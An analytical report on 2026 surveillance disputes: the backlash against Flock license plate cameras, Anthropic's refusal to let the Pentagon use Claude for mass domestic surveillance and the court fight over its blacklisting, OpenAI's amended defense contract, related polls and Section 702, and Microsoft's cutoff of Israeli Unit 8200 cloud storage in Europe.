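Two Republican-led states restricted license plate cameras within days of each other. On August 28, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (Alajaji and Schwartz, 2026) notes that his order came as the Texas Tribune was about to publish an investigation showing that a state agency had quietly put at least $30 million into a surveillance network. On August 31, Florida's transportation department ordered the removal of all plate readers from land along state highways within 30 days, revoked existing permits and barred officials from issuing new ones. Governor Ron DeSantis said he did not want "a surveillance state".

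The Texas order cuts off one source of money for the cameras, while the Florida order limits where they can be placed. Local police in Texas can still pay for cameras with city, county, federal or private funds. The Florida order does not cover city streets, county roads, driveways or parking lots, where many cameras stand. Neither order restricts what police may do with the scans they still collect.

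The indirect effect may be larger. Alajaji and Schwartz report a surge of Florida governments canceling or pausing contracts after the order. A Republican council member who had worried about seeming soft on crime could now cite the governor to justify doing the same.

### Proposition 319 and the midterms

Arizona voters approved Proposition 319 in November 2026 with about 61 percent in favor, but the result is a poor measure of opinion about Flock and shows at most that Arizonans distrust cameras over the road. Wong (2026), in *2026 Election*, describes the measure as a restriction on automated traffic cameras, which catch drivers who speed or run red lights, and nothing in that description extends it to the plate readers that police use in investigations. Traffic cameras exist to fine drivers, and many people vote against them for that reason alone. The campaign did include arguments about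 privacy, but opponents of the measure argued about safety at intersections, which has no bearing on a network that helps police look for cars.

Flock became an issue in races across the country. *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* (Rankin, 2026) found candidates of both parties competing to oppose it. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, and his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, both supported a statewide ban. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley promised strict transparency laws, while the Republican Tom Tiffany promised to pause state funding. Their parties then argued over who had come to the issue late. Rhode Island's governor paused new installations weeks before his primary.

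When both candidates in a race opposed the cameras, the result doesn't show how much voters care about the issue. The campaigns are better evidence of what candidates thought voters wanted. A few candidates defended the technology or took a middle position, as did police organizations. Mitchell Davis III, president of the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives, told Rankin that communities should write proper guidelines and punish misuse instead of removing the cameras. President Trump first said his administration was studying the matter. He later said "I like them," according to TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras*.

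Some voters connected the cameras with data centers. Josh Chavez, who installs heating and cooling systems in West Texas and speaks out against data centers there, described the cameras to Rankin as an attempt by the government to gain power "in a partnership with Big Tech".

### State laws, courts and Congress

States have mostly written rules on how plate data can be used. Connecticut set strict limits on access to the data in 2026, according to the ACLU. Winona Radio reports that Washington's legislature took up a privacy law after a University of Washington report documented federal agents using camera data to pull over immigrants.

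Illinois and California had restricted the sharing of license plate data before the backlash began, but agencies shared it anyway. The sharing in Illinois came to light only because the secretary of state audited a sample of searches. In California, the attorney general sued El Cajon over alleged sharing with federal agencies. California's state auditor had reported in 2020 that none of the four agencies it examined had ever audited users' searches. Unless someone outside the department checks the logs, such rules depend on the honesty of the people they restrict. Mourtgos and Adams mention a Milwaukee internal affairs detective who was investigating a colleague's misuse of the system and now faces charges over 20 searches of his own, each of which he had logged as "test" or "training". In one Missouri city, officers gave only a single word as the reason for 85 percent of searches.

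Courts could require police to get a warrant before searching past scans, whether or not a city has canceled its Flock contract. The ACLU and EFF sued San Jose over warrantless searches in November 2025, and in April 2026 the ACLU argued before a federal appeals court that plate reader networks violate the Fourth Amendment.

The main proposals in Congress differ over whether to allow the cameras. Seets cites a bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, that would set safeguards for them, and one from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley that would ban them. Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, co-sponsored a third bill, which would stop federal agencies from using Flock or other surveillance technology and bar federal funding for local cameras. None has become law. Barrett's bill would address the federal access that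 started the cancellations. Cities can control that access only by withholding their data.

### What Flock changed

On August 13, 2026, days after the Post's report on stalking, Flock announced new limits. It cut the default retention period for scans from 30 days to seven, with an "Evidence Mode" that preserves data for an active investigation. Every agency would have to use a tool that flags unusual searches, and FOX 29's *Flock Safety to tighten surveillance rules, audit checks following backlash* (2026) reports that previously optional guardrails would become mandatory by January 1.

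Shorter retention leaves about a quarter as much history to search. That protects people from an officer who decides to look into their past month, but it does little against one who looks up the same plate every few days, as allegedly happened in the Kentucky case. It does nothing against hot list alerts, which arrive as the car passes the camera.

Langley also conceded that police should need an active case number to search. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) replies that police should need a warrant from a judge, and asks what would stop Flock from reversing course. A case number doesn't prove that a search is related to the case, since an officer can enter a real one while looking for someone else. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* similarly objects that many of the new features work only if customers enforce them.

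Audits have uncovered possible misuse. One Georgia department fired five officers after Flock's flagging tool picked up suspicious patterns. The sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, reviewed 758 searches and marked 85 for a closer look, some of which turned out to be legitimate.

Cancellations continued after the announcement, including in Minnesota and Rhode Island. Flock had offered police a better way to audit themselves, but the safeguard that respondents to the National Policing Institute survey chose most often, at 41.8 percent, was an independent audit. That difference may explain why cities kept canceling even though most people said they would support the cameras more if their police adopted the right safeguards. Mourtgos and Adams propose something closer to the public's choice, modeled on the FBI, which audits the agencies that use its databases and can cut off their access.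 In December Flock promised to release another product within weeks to prevent misuse, but did not explain how it would work.

### Destroyed cameras

Some opponents vandalized cameras instead of waiting for a vote. By late August, vandals had attacked Flock cameras in at least 36 states, according to an NPR count cited by ABC News. They sawed down poles and shot at the devices. Police in one Florida city made a decoy camera with a 3D printer, watched it for five days and arrested a man who knocked it down. He faced three felony charges, partly because he told officers he thought the camera was worth at least $1,000. Days earlier, the city council had considered a resolution to end the city's use of Flock.

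In Ohio, a grand jury declined to bring felony charges against a man accused of destroying a camera. Jurors may have sympathized with him or thought a felony charge too severe for the damage. The attacks are a sign of how strongly some people feel, since attackers risk prison, but a few hundred people could be responsible for all of them. Opponents also published Langley's home address, which did not get any cameras removed. Thefts reduced the number of cameras in Winona, Minnesota, where the city declined in August to replace the stolen ones.

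## Anthropic's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance

In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. By March 2026 the department had declared Anthropic a risk to national security, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. Anthropic tried to limit how its own customer used its product, whereas Flock let police departments decide how to use its cameras, and city councils had to restrain them.

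### The demand and the refusal

Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on February 26, that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and that agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. That month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to grant the military broader access or lose the contract. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted permission for "any lawful use".

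Amodei refused to allow two uses of Anthropic's AI, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which he said the company's contracts had never included. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, so better technology would not remove that objection. He accepted lawful foreign intelligence work. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was possibly temporary. He thought current AI was too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, and he had offered to work with the department on improving it.

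Amodei said the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to invoke the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force the company to drop the safeguards. He called the last two threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

President Trump then ordered the whole federal government to stop working with Anthropic. In an interview covered by Fortune (2026), Amodei said that the company was patriotic, in response to the accusation that he was endangering troops. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company. Hegseth did so under two laws, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). He also ordered military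 contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

### OpenAI's contract and its amendment

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, hours after Anthropic's refusal, according to an AFP report carried by Space War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses. They let the department use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", required intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment and several statutes, and barred using the models for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". Because existing law defined the limit on monitoring, it was unclear whether the clause barred surveillance that the law allows, such as analyzing data bought from brokers.

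On March 2 OpenAI and the department added two sentences. The first bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second extends the ban to deliberate tracking with purchased personal data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

The second sentence covered the example Amodei had given four days earlier, yet the department still blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI wrote that it did not know why Anthropic had failed to get a deal and that it had told the government Anthropic should not be designated a risk. The outcomes may have differed because Anthropic's exceptions would have applied even to surveillance that the government considered legal, while OpenAI's new clause begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which lets the department argue that the clause does not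 forbid lawful programs.

EFF objected to the words "applicable law" because the government has long interpreted them loosely enough to allow mass surveillance. Tech Policy Press asked what "intentional" and "deliberate" mean for Americans whose records are in a large dataset that an agency collected for another purpose. For example, an analyst could buy the location records of a million phones to find one foreign agent and ask the model to look for unusual patterns. Most of the phones might belong to Americans, but the analyst could say that tracking them was not intentional.

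OpenAI has responded to such doubts partly with technical safeguards. Its models run only in the cloud, where it operates its own safety software and can check for forbidden uses, and its staff with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke it. Outsiders cannot verify any of this because the work is classified. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, said the amended text addressed the legitimate questions about legal surveillance by AI, but that the world should not have to rely on trusting AI labs or intelligence agencies.

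### Who should decide what the government may do with AI

The Pentagon's case rests on accountability. Voters elect the president, Congress writes the laws and courts enforce them, but nobody elected Anthropic. If every supplier could exclude lawful uses it disliked, military policy would depend on a few companies' terms of service. The Pentagon also worried that a model with built-in restrictions might stop working in the middle of an operation, a concern the appeals court later accepted. One Republican voter quoted in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) compared Anthropic to a fork maker forbidding customers to eat right-handed.

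Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions and may choose its contractors. But he argued that "lawful" sets too low a bar because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. The ACLU and CDT added, in a brief on surveillance law filed in Anthropic's case, that existing legal protections are weakly enforced and open to abuse.

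Anthropic refused to supply its model for mass domestic surveillance, and the government found another supplier the same day. One objection to the refusal is that outdated laws are a reason to pass new ones, and that a company's executives have no better claim than a general to decide for the public in the meantime. The government's quick switch answers the second part, since it shows that Anthropic had not vetoed national policy. But it also means that the refusal alone protected very few people, because agencies kept the data they had bought and could analyze it with another company's model.

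The refusal may have mattered more through its effect on OpenAI, which would have had less reason to write a clause about purchased data if Anthropic had not publicly named such data as the problem. A contractual limit like this takes effect when the parties sign and needs no legislation. Microsoft also acted without legislation when it withdrew some services from an Israeli military customer in 2025. Such limits last only as long as the company is willing and able to keep them.

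### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on March 9. It had to go to two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company, finding that its products were no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She concluded that the government acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

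On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute gave the department enough reason to think the model might be unreliable in military operations. The majority rejected the claim that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law on supply chain risks does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

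Reliability and retaliation are separate questions, and the majority's answer on reliability is plausible but limited. A general who cannot predict when software will refuse an order has a reason to avoid it. That is a better reason for choosing another product than for a formal blacklisting, since Anthropic had announced its two exceptions in advance and offered to keep Claude running until a replacement was ready.

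The designation that survived restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Lin's order still protects the company's business with other agencies and with contractors' civilian operations. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. On October 13, it asked the appeals court to reconsider, Reuters reported in *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (November 20, 2026), Morse expected the full court to rehear the case because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the September ruling stands, other AI companies will know that refusing a lawful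 use can cost them more than the contract itself.

### Four polls in three weeks

Pollsters asked about the dispute while it was happening. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey that the polling firm Morning Consult conducted the day before Amodei's statement. ITIF is the think tank where Daniel Castro, who had criticized San Francisco's face recognition ban, works. Morning Consult also ran the poll in Rocco (2026), *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) presents a poll that the firm Data for Progress conducted for the group, which campaigns against warrantless surveillance. Change Research, a polling firm, surveyed voters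 in the week Anthropic sued.

| Published by | Sample | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 1,976 adults, February 25 | Does AI monitoring without a warrant violate the Fourth Amendment? | 70% agree |
| ITIF | same | Is AI mass surveillance too dangerous, or necessary for safety? | 54% to 30% |
| ITIF | same | May AI companies restrict uses, or must they give the military full access? | 53% to 29% |
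| ITIF | same | Is penalizing Anthropic overreach, or necessary? | 47% to 29% |
| Rocco | 2,200 adults, March 6–8 | Are you concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance? | 76% concerned |
| Demand Progress | 1,251 likely voters, March 6–8 | Should the government be able to force AI companies to give unrestricted access for analyzing citizens' data? | 66% no |
| Demand Progress | same | The same, for military operations? | 53% no |
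| Change Research | 1,541 registered voters, March 8–12 | Do you side with Anthropic or with Hegseth? | 47% to 31% |

Seventy percent of respondents agreed that warrantless AI monitoring is unconstitutional, but only 47 percent supported Anthropic when asked about the penalty against it. Most of that gap appears in questions that don't mention companies. The 70 percent were responding to a single statement with no opposing argument, and when the same survey offered safety as a reason for mass surveillance, 54 percent opposed it. Support for companies' right to refuse was similar, at 53 percent. The wording of the constitutional question probably explains more of the gap than dislike of Anthropic does.

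The Change Research question did not mention surveillance, at least as the firm summarizes it. It described Anthropic's rules as limits on military use "to prevent misuse" and Hegseth's position as a duty to support national defense without conditions. This wording gave voters who admired the military a reason to choose Hegseth, without telling those who feared surveillance that it was at issue. Demand Progress's two questions, which differ mainly in the purpose of the access, also suggest that the stated purpose affects responses. Opposition to forced access was 13 points higher when the purpose was analyzing citizens' data than when it was military operations.

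Party loyalty did the rest, as the percentages for each side of the dispute show:

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrantless AI monitoring violates the Fourth Amendment | 74 | 71 | ITIF |
| Companies have a responsibility to set limits | 73 | 65 | ITIF |
| AI mass surveillance is too dangerous | 63 | 45 | ITIF |
| Companies may restrict uses | 58 | 43 | ITIF |
| Penalizing Anthropic is overreach (people aware of the dispute) | 57 | 39 | ITIF |
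| Side with Anthropic over Hegseth | 78 | 14 | Change Research |

Democrats and Republicans differ by 3 points on the constitutional principle but by 64 points when the choice is between Anthropic and a Republican defense secretary. Some of this change may be due to timing, since Trump publicly attacked Anthropic between the two surveys, and the surveys also sampled different populations. But YouGov's June survey found a similar pattern, with opinion far more divided on the president's handling of surveillance than views on most kinds of surveillance would suggest. Independents, who had no party leader to follow, sided with Anthropic by 60 percent to 17 percent.

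News coverage seems to have made people more likely to take a side, with less effect on the balance between the sides. In ITIF's survey, 56 percent had heard little or nothing about the dispute and 12 percent had heard a lot. Among those aware of it, 50 percent called the penalty overreach and 35 percent called it necessary, compared with 47 and 29 percent in the memo's summary figures, which apparently cover all adults. People who knew about the dispute were therefore less often unsure, and the share calling the penalty necessary was 6 points higher among them, while the share calling it overreach was 3 points higher.

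The sponsors had stakes in the results. A week before ARI published its poll, its president and a vice president had signed a letter, with other former defense and intelligence officials, asking Congress to investigate the designation. ARI's question was also easy to agree with, because someone can be concerned that AI "could" enable surveillance without expecting it to happen. Demand Progress was campaigning against the renewal of a surveillance law. ITIF's stake is less clear, since it had defended police use of face recognition but still reported a majority against AI mass surveillance. YouGov's figures also show opposition, so the sponsors' interests don't mean the pollsters invented it, but a headline such as "three-quarters of Americans" reports the answer to the most favorable question. The safest estimate of support for Anthropic is a little under half the public, with a fifth to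 a quarter undecided.

### Cancellations and criticism from staff

According to The Decoder, some ChatGPT users canceled their accounts after OpenAI's deal and moved to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store. OpenAI employees publicly questioned the agreement. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead the company's geopolitics team, told TechRadar that the biggest losers were ordinary people and civilians in conflict zones.

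First place in an app chart shows a rush of downloads, but some of those users may have been curious about a company in the news rather than angry about surveillance. Changing apps also takes only a few minutes. Even so, the pressure led OpenAI to amend a signed defense contract within three days, and few of the local campaigns achieved a comparable result. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Axios, *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*, 2026).

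These customers had an unusually clear target because they knew which agency would use which company's models, which people who live near a data center can rarely find out. OpenAI's service to the Pentagon runs only in the cloud, and therefore in data centers, but the reported anger was about the contract. Customers could threaten the company's income directly, without going through a zoning board.

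### What Congress did

If the law lags behind AI, Congress can change it, and it had a deadline for doing so in 2026. Section 702, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications from US providers, was due to expire on April 20. The provision partly determines what "any lawful use" of an AI model would include, because the FBI searches that collection for Americans' messages without a warrant, and a model can speed up those searches.

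Congress extended the FISA surveillance program to June 12 but could not agree on a further extension. A procedural vote failed in the Senate on June 5, when seven Republicans joined Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On June 11 the House failed to pass a short extension and left for a recess, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported, and the authority lapsed the next day. Opponents from both parties had enough votes to stop a renewal, but they did not pass the warrant requirement many of them wanted.

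The lapse also changed little in practice, because the court's yearly approval keeps the collection going until March 2027. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

After the midterm elections, the government again pressed Congress to renew Section 702. The heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the CIA warned that delay would put lives at risk, and the government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the program. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill, and that the new Democratic majority would probably reform the program. Two Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, also wanted to renew it before the new members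 arrived, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

On November 12, Demand Progress and 26 other groups asked congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defense bill. They wanted to require warrants for searches about Americans and end government purchases from data brokers. In *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), Demand Progress adviser Hajar Hammado cited the outcry over Flock cameras as proof that Americans reject mass surveillance. The outcry is weaker evidence than that, because a driver can object to roadside cameras and still want spies to read a foreign agent's email. The group's own March poll found that 12 percent of voters wanted to renew Section 702 unchanged, 37 percent wanted to renew it only with limits on buying personal data, and 37 percent wanted to end it. About half would therefore have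 renewed it in some form, which supports reform better than it supports letting the law expire.

Proposals on military AI went further on weapons than on surveillance. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to the defense bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, June 2026). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed reporting requirements for large AI contractors and voluntary guidance for companies (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026).

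None of these proposals, nor the bills to stop agencies from buying brokers' data, had become law by mid-November. On November 18, the House and Senate were still negotiating the defense bill and had not decided whether it would include Section 702. A warrant rule would protect only Americans' communications. It would not cover purchased data, the gap Amodei had cited in February, unless Congress also accepted the privacy groups' second demand.

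## Microsoft, Israeli military surveillance and data centers in Europe

In August 2025 journalists reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft data centers in the Netherlands and Ireland. People who live near a data center can seldom learn what it stores, but these reports allowed protesters, members of parliament and Microsoft employees to object to specific data at specific sites. Within two months Microsoft had cut off some of the services involved, though the recordings had apparently already been moved to another country.

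### What Unit 8200 stored

The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported jointly, using leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* describes a meeting in late 2021 between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA. Sariel won support for a separate, specially secured area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and the system began operating in 2022.

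Israel controls much of the Palestinian telephone network and had long intercepted calls, so the limit on its surveillance was storage. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, while Azure had room for the calls of millions of people, usually for about a month. Officers no longer had to choose a target before recording and could listen to the past calls of anyone who later interested them.

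According to the leaked files, data centers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, and a smaller amount was stored in Ireland. Some of this data may have belonged to other military units. Sources later told the Guardian that the archive of calls was as large as 8,000 terabytes, which would be about 140 million hours at the same rate.

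Three sources from Unit 8200 said the archive had helped to prepare airstrikes. One said that officers planning to strike a person in a crowded area would examine calls made by people nearby. Another said that when the army wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank without a good enough reason, the archive supplied an "excuse". Several sources said it had prevented attacks on Israelis. Outsiders cannot check any of these anonymous accounts, though the system did not warn of the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023.

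### How the military used AI

*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation that predates the August one, gives the best account of AI on Azure. It quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who worked with the systems. The Israeli military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, texts and audio messages. Officers then searched the text for terms and patterns, such as two people giving each other directions, and checked the results against the military's own targeting systems. According to company data, the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI tools in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the October attack.

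Before the move to Azure, Unit 8200 already used its own automated system, known as "noisy message", which scanned text messages between Palestinians in the West Bank and gave each a risk rating based on suspicious words.

Mistakes in transcripts and translations could have grave consequences. One intelligence officer told the AP that he had seen targeting errors caused by incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military said that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations and that its AI tools produced targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy".

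### The pressure on Microsoft

Employees had been protesting for months before the August reports. In May 2025, an employee interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference. That month, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. In July, 60 investors holding $80 million in shares, a tiny fraction of the company, asked Microsoft to examine how it monitored customers who misuse AI.

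The August investigation gave protesters a specific site to target. Within days, activists from the Dutch group Geef Tegengas ("Push Back") climbed onto the roof of Microsoft's data center near Middenmeer, north of Amsterdam, according to Arab News' *Dutch activists scale Microsoft data center roof over Israeli military use* (2025). On August 15, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The following week, workers occupied part of the company's headquarters, and CTech reported that staff also occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

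On September 11, the Dutch politicians Teunissen, Van Baarle and Dobbe (2025) asked the government in a parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Teunissen c.s*, to commission an independent inquiry and to suspend the expansion of the Middenmeer data center until the inquiry was finished. The economic affairs minister, Karremans (2025), told parliament on September 23 that he could not judge whether the data center was holding the calls.

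### What Microsoft found and switched off

Two days later Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the second review had so far found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. Its standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

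Dutch News' *Israel used Microsoft's Dutch data centre for mass surveillance* (2025) presented Smith's memo as an admission about Middenmeer, but the memo does not name that site or state that the surveillance took place. The reviewers looked only at Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages. They could see that the ministry used a lot of storage, but they did not have access to the customer's content and so could not listen to any calls.

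Microsoft had said that Nadella joined the 2021 meeting for only 10 minutes and that the company had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The leaked documents suggest, however, that its engineers understood that the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. The Israeli military had said that it acted in accordance with international law and that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. That last claim is hard to reconcile with Smith's findings, unless the military did not count buying storage from Microsoft as working with the company.

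Microsoft kept most of its business with the ministry. No Azure for Apartheid, the employees' campaign group, welcomed the decision but said Microsoft had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). On October 10, Human Rights Watch published a letter from several rights groups asking the company to suspend any other work that contributed to abuses (*Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses*, 2025). In June 2026, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirmed that the company still supplied the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including language translation. The AP's source had described translation as part of the processing of intercepted calls.

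### Where the recordings went

Unit 8200 had probably moved the archive by the time Microsoft acted. *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the Guardian's follow-up report as carried by the Irish Examiner, cites sources who said the unit transferred the recordings out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to the newspaper, and it is not publicly known whether the transfer to Amazon took place.

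Berger (2025) notes in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that Israeli news outlets quoted military officials as saying the unit had anticipated the cutoff, backed up its data and lost no operational capability. Officials have a motive to play down a setback, but the early transfer supports their claim. The surveillance most likely continued elsewhere. Microsoft may have imposed some cost and delay, though one of +972's sources said Azure had been more expensive than buying servers.

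In the longer term, the episode could lead intelligence agencies to avoid foreign providers. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) presented the episode as support for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's argument that Israel should become self-sufficient in security industries. An agency with its own servers would have no supplier that could cut off its service or whose staff could leak documents about it.

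### Who can make a provider act

A provider can enforce its own terms quickly and across borders. Microsoft cut off the services 50 days after the Guardian's article, without a court order or a new law, and the customer was a foreign military that Dutch and Irish legislators could not regulate directly. Unlike Anthropic, which had told the Pentagon in advance which uses it refused, Microsoft applied general terms to a system that had been running for about three years.

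Microsoft alone could decide to enforce those terms, and it did so only after leaks reached the press. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, concludes that outside journalism and the legal review triggered the decision, not dissent inside the company. That understates the role of insiders, since the journalists relied on leaked Microsoft files and sources within the company. The first review, which followed earlier press reports and employee complaints, had cleared Microsoft. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy promises to customers.

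Microsoft also chose and paid the law firm that checked its conduct, and published only a summary of the result. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out that nobody examined the contents of the data. The Israeli ministry could argue that its use was legitimate, but the people on the recordings had no equivalent right to be heard.

The first review may have failed because headquarters depended on employees in Israel for information. According to IHRB, senior executives faced the possibility that staff there had concealed what they knew. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that the inquiry looked at conflicting loyalties among employees in Tel Aviv, some of whom had served in Unit 8200. The head of Microsoft's Israeli business and several managers left in 2026, and IHRB says the subsidiary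 now reports to Microsoft France.

Microsoft has since promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, closer oversight of employees with foreign security clearances, periodic reviews of sensitive projects and better training. Staff can now report concerns anonymously through an internal portal. These measures address the ignorance at headquarters, but Microsoft still has a rule against looking at customers' content, so it depends on contracts, billing records and informants to detect misuse.

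Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, thinks technology companies matter as a check because courts and agencies' internal watchdogs tend to defer to the state on security. He also asks how far a company should go in refusing its products. If Microsoft objects to a surveillance program and not just to hosting it, the objection might extend to Word or Windows on the officers' computers. A company that can end an abusive program can also end a lawful one that saves lives. Berger recommends clear public policies and suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the government should have a say.

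Competitors further weaken one company's terms as a limit on surveillance. Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus, and in May 2026 EFF wrote that neither had been as responsive as Microsoft. If a customer can move thousands of terabytes from one provider to another, a common rule for all providers would limit surveillance more than one company's terms.

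### Complaints to data protection authorities

European data protection law offers such a rule, and it applies partly because of where the servers are located. In 2022, according to +972, an opinion from Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws requiring companies to check for human rights abuses could lead to orders restricting services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. In June 2026, IHRB wrote that Microsoft was also alarmed by its legal exposure in Europe.

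The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in December 2025. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* summarizes the council's allegation that the processing of the calls "facilitated war crimes, crimes against humanity, and genocide". Israel denies committing genocide. A regulator can demand access to records that Microsoft declined to open, but it can hardly inspect an archive that has been moved out of the European Union.

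A newer complaint concerns data that may still be in Europe. On December 7, 2026, the Dutch organization the Rights Forum and the campaign group Ekō asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Al Munasseq, an Israeli military app through which Palestinians apply for permits to travel, work or get medical treatment. Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026) reports that applicants submit photographs and fingerprints, and must send a selfie with their location switched on to prove they have returned. Amnesty International's technical analysis found that Microsoft's cloud services in the Netherlands process requests from the app.

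Microsoft said it would investigate and answer any questions from regulators. The Israeli unit that runs the app called it "entirely voluntary" and said people could get the same services in other ways. Novara Media, however, reports that Palestinians must use it to get permits. The regulators' decision could depend on that dispute, because consent means little if people can't get a permit without the app. Serious violations carry fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

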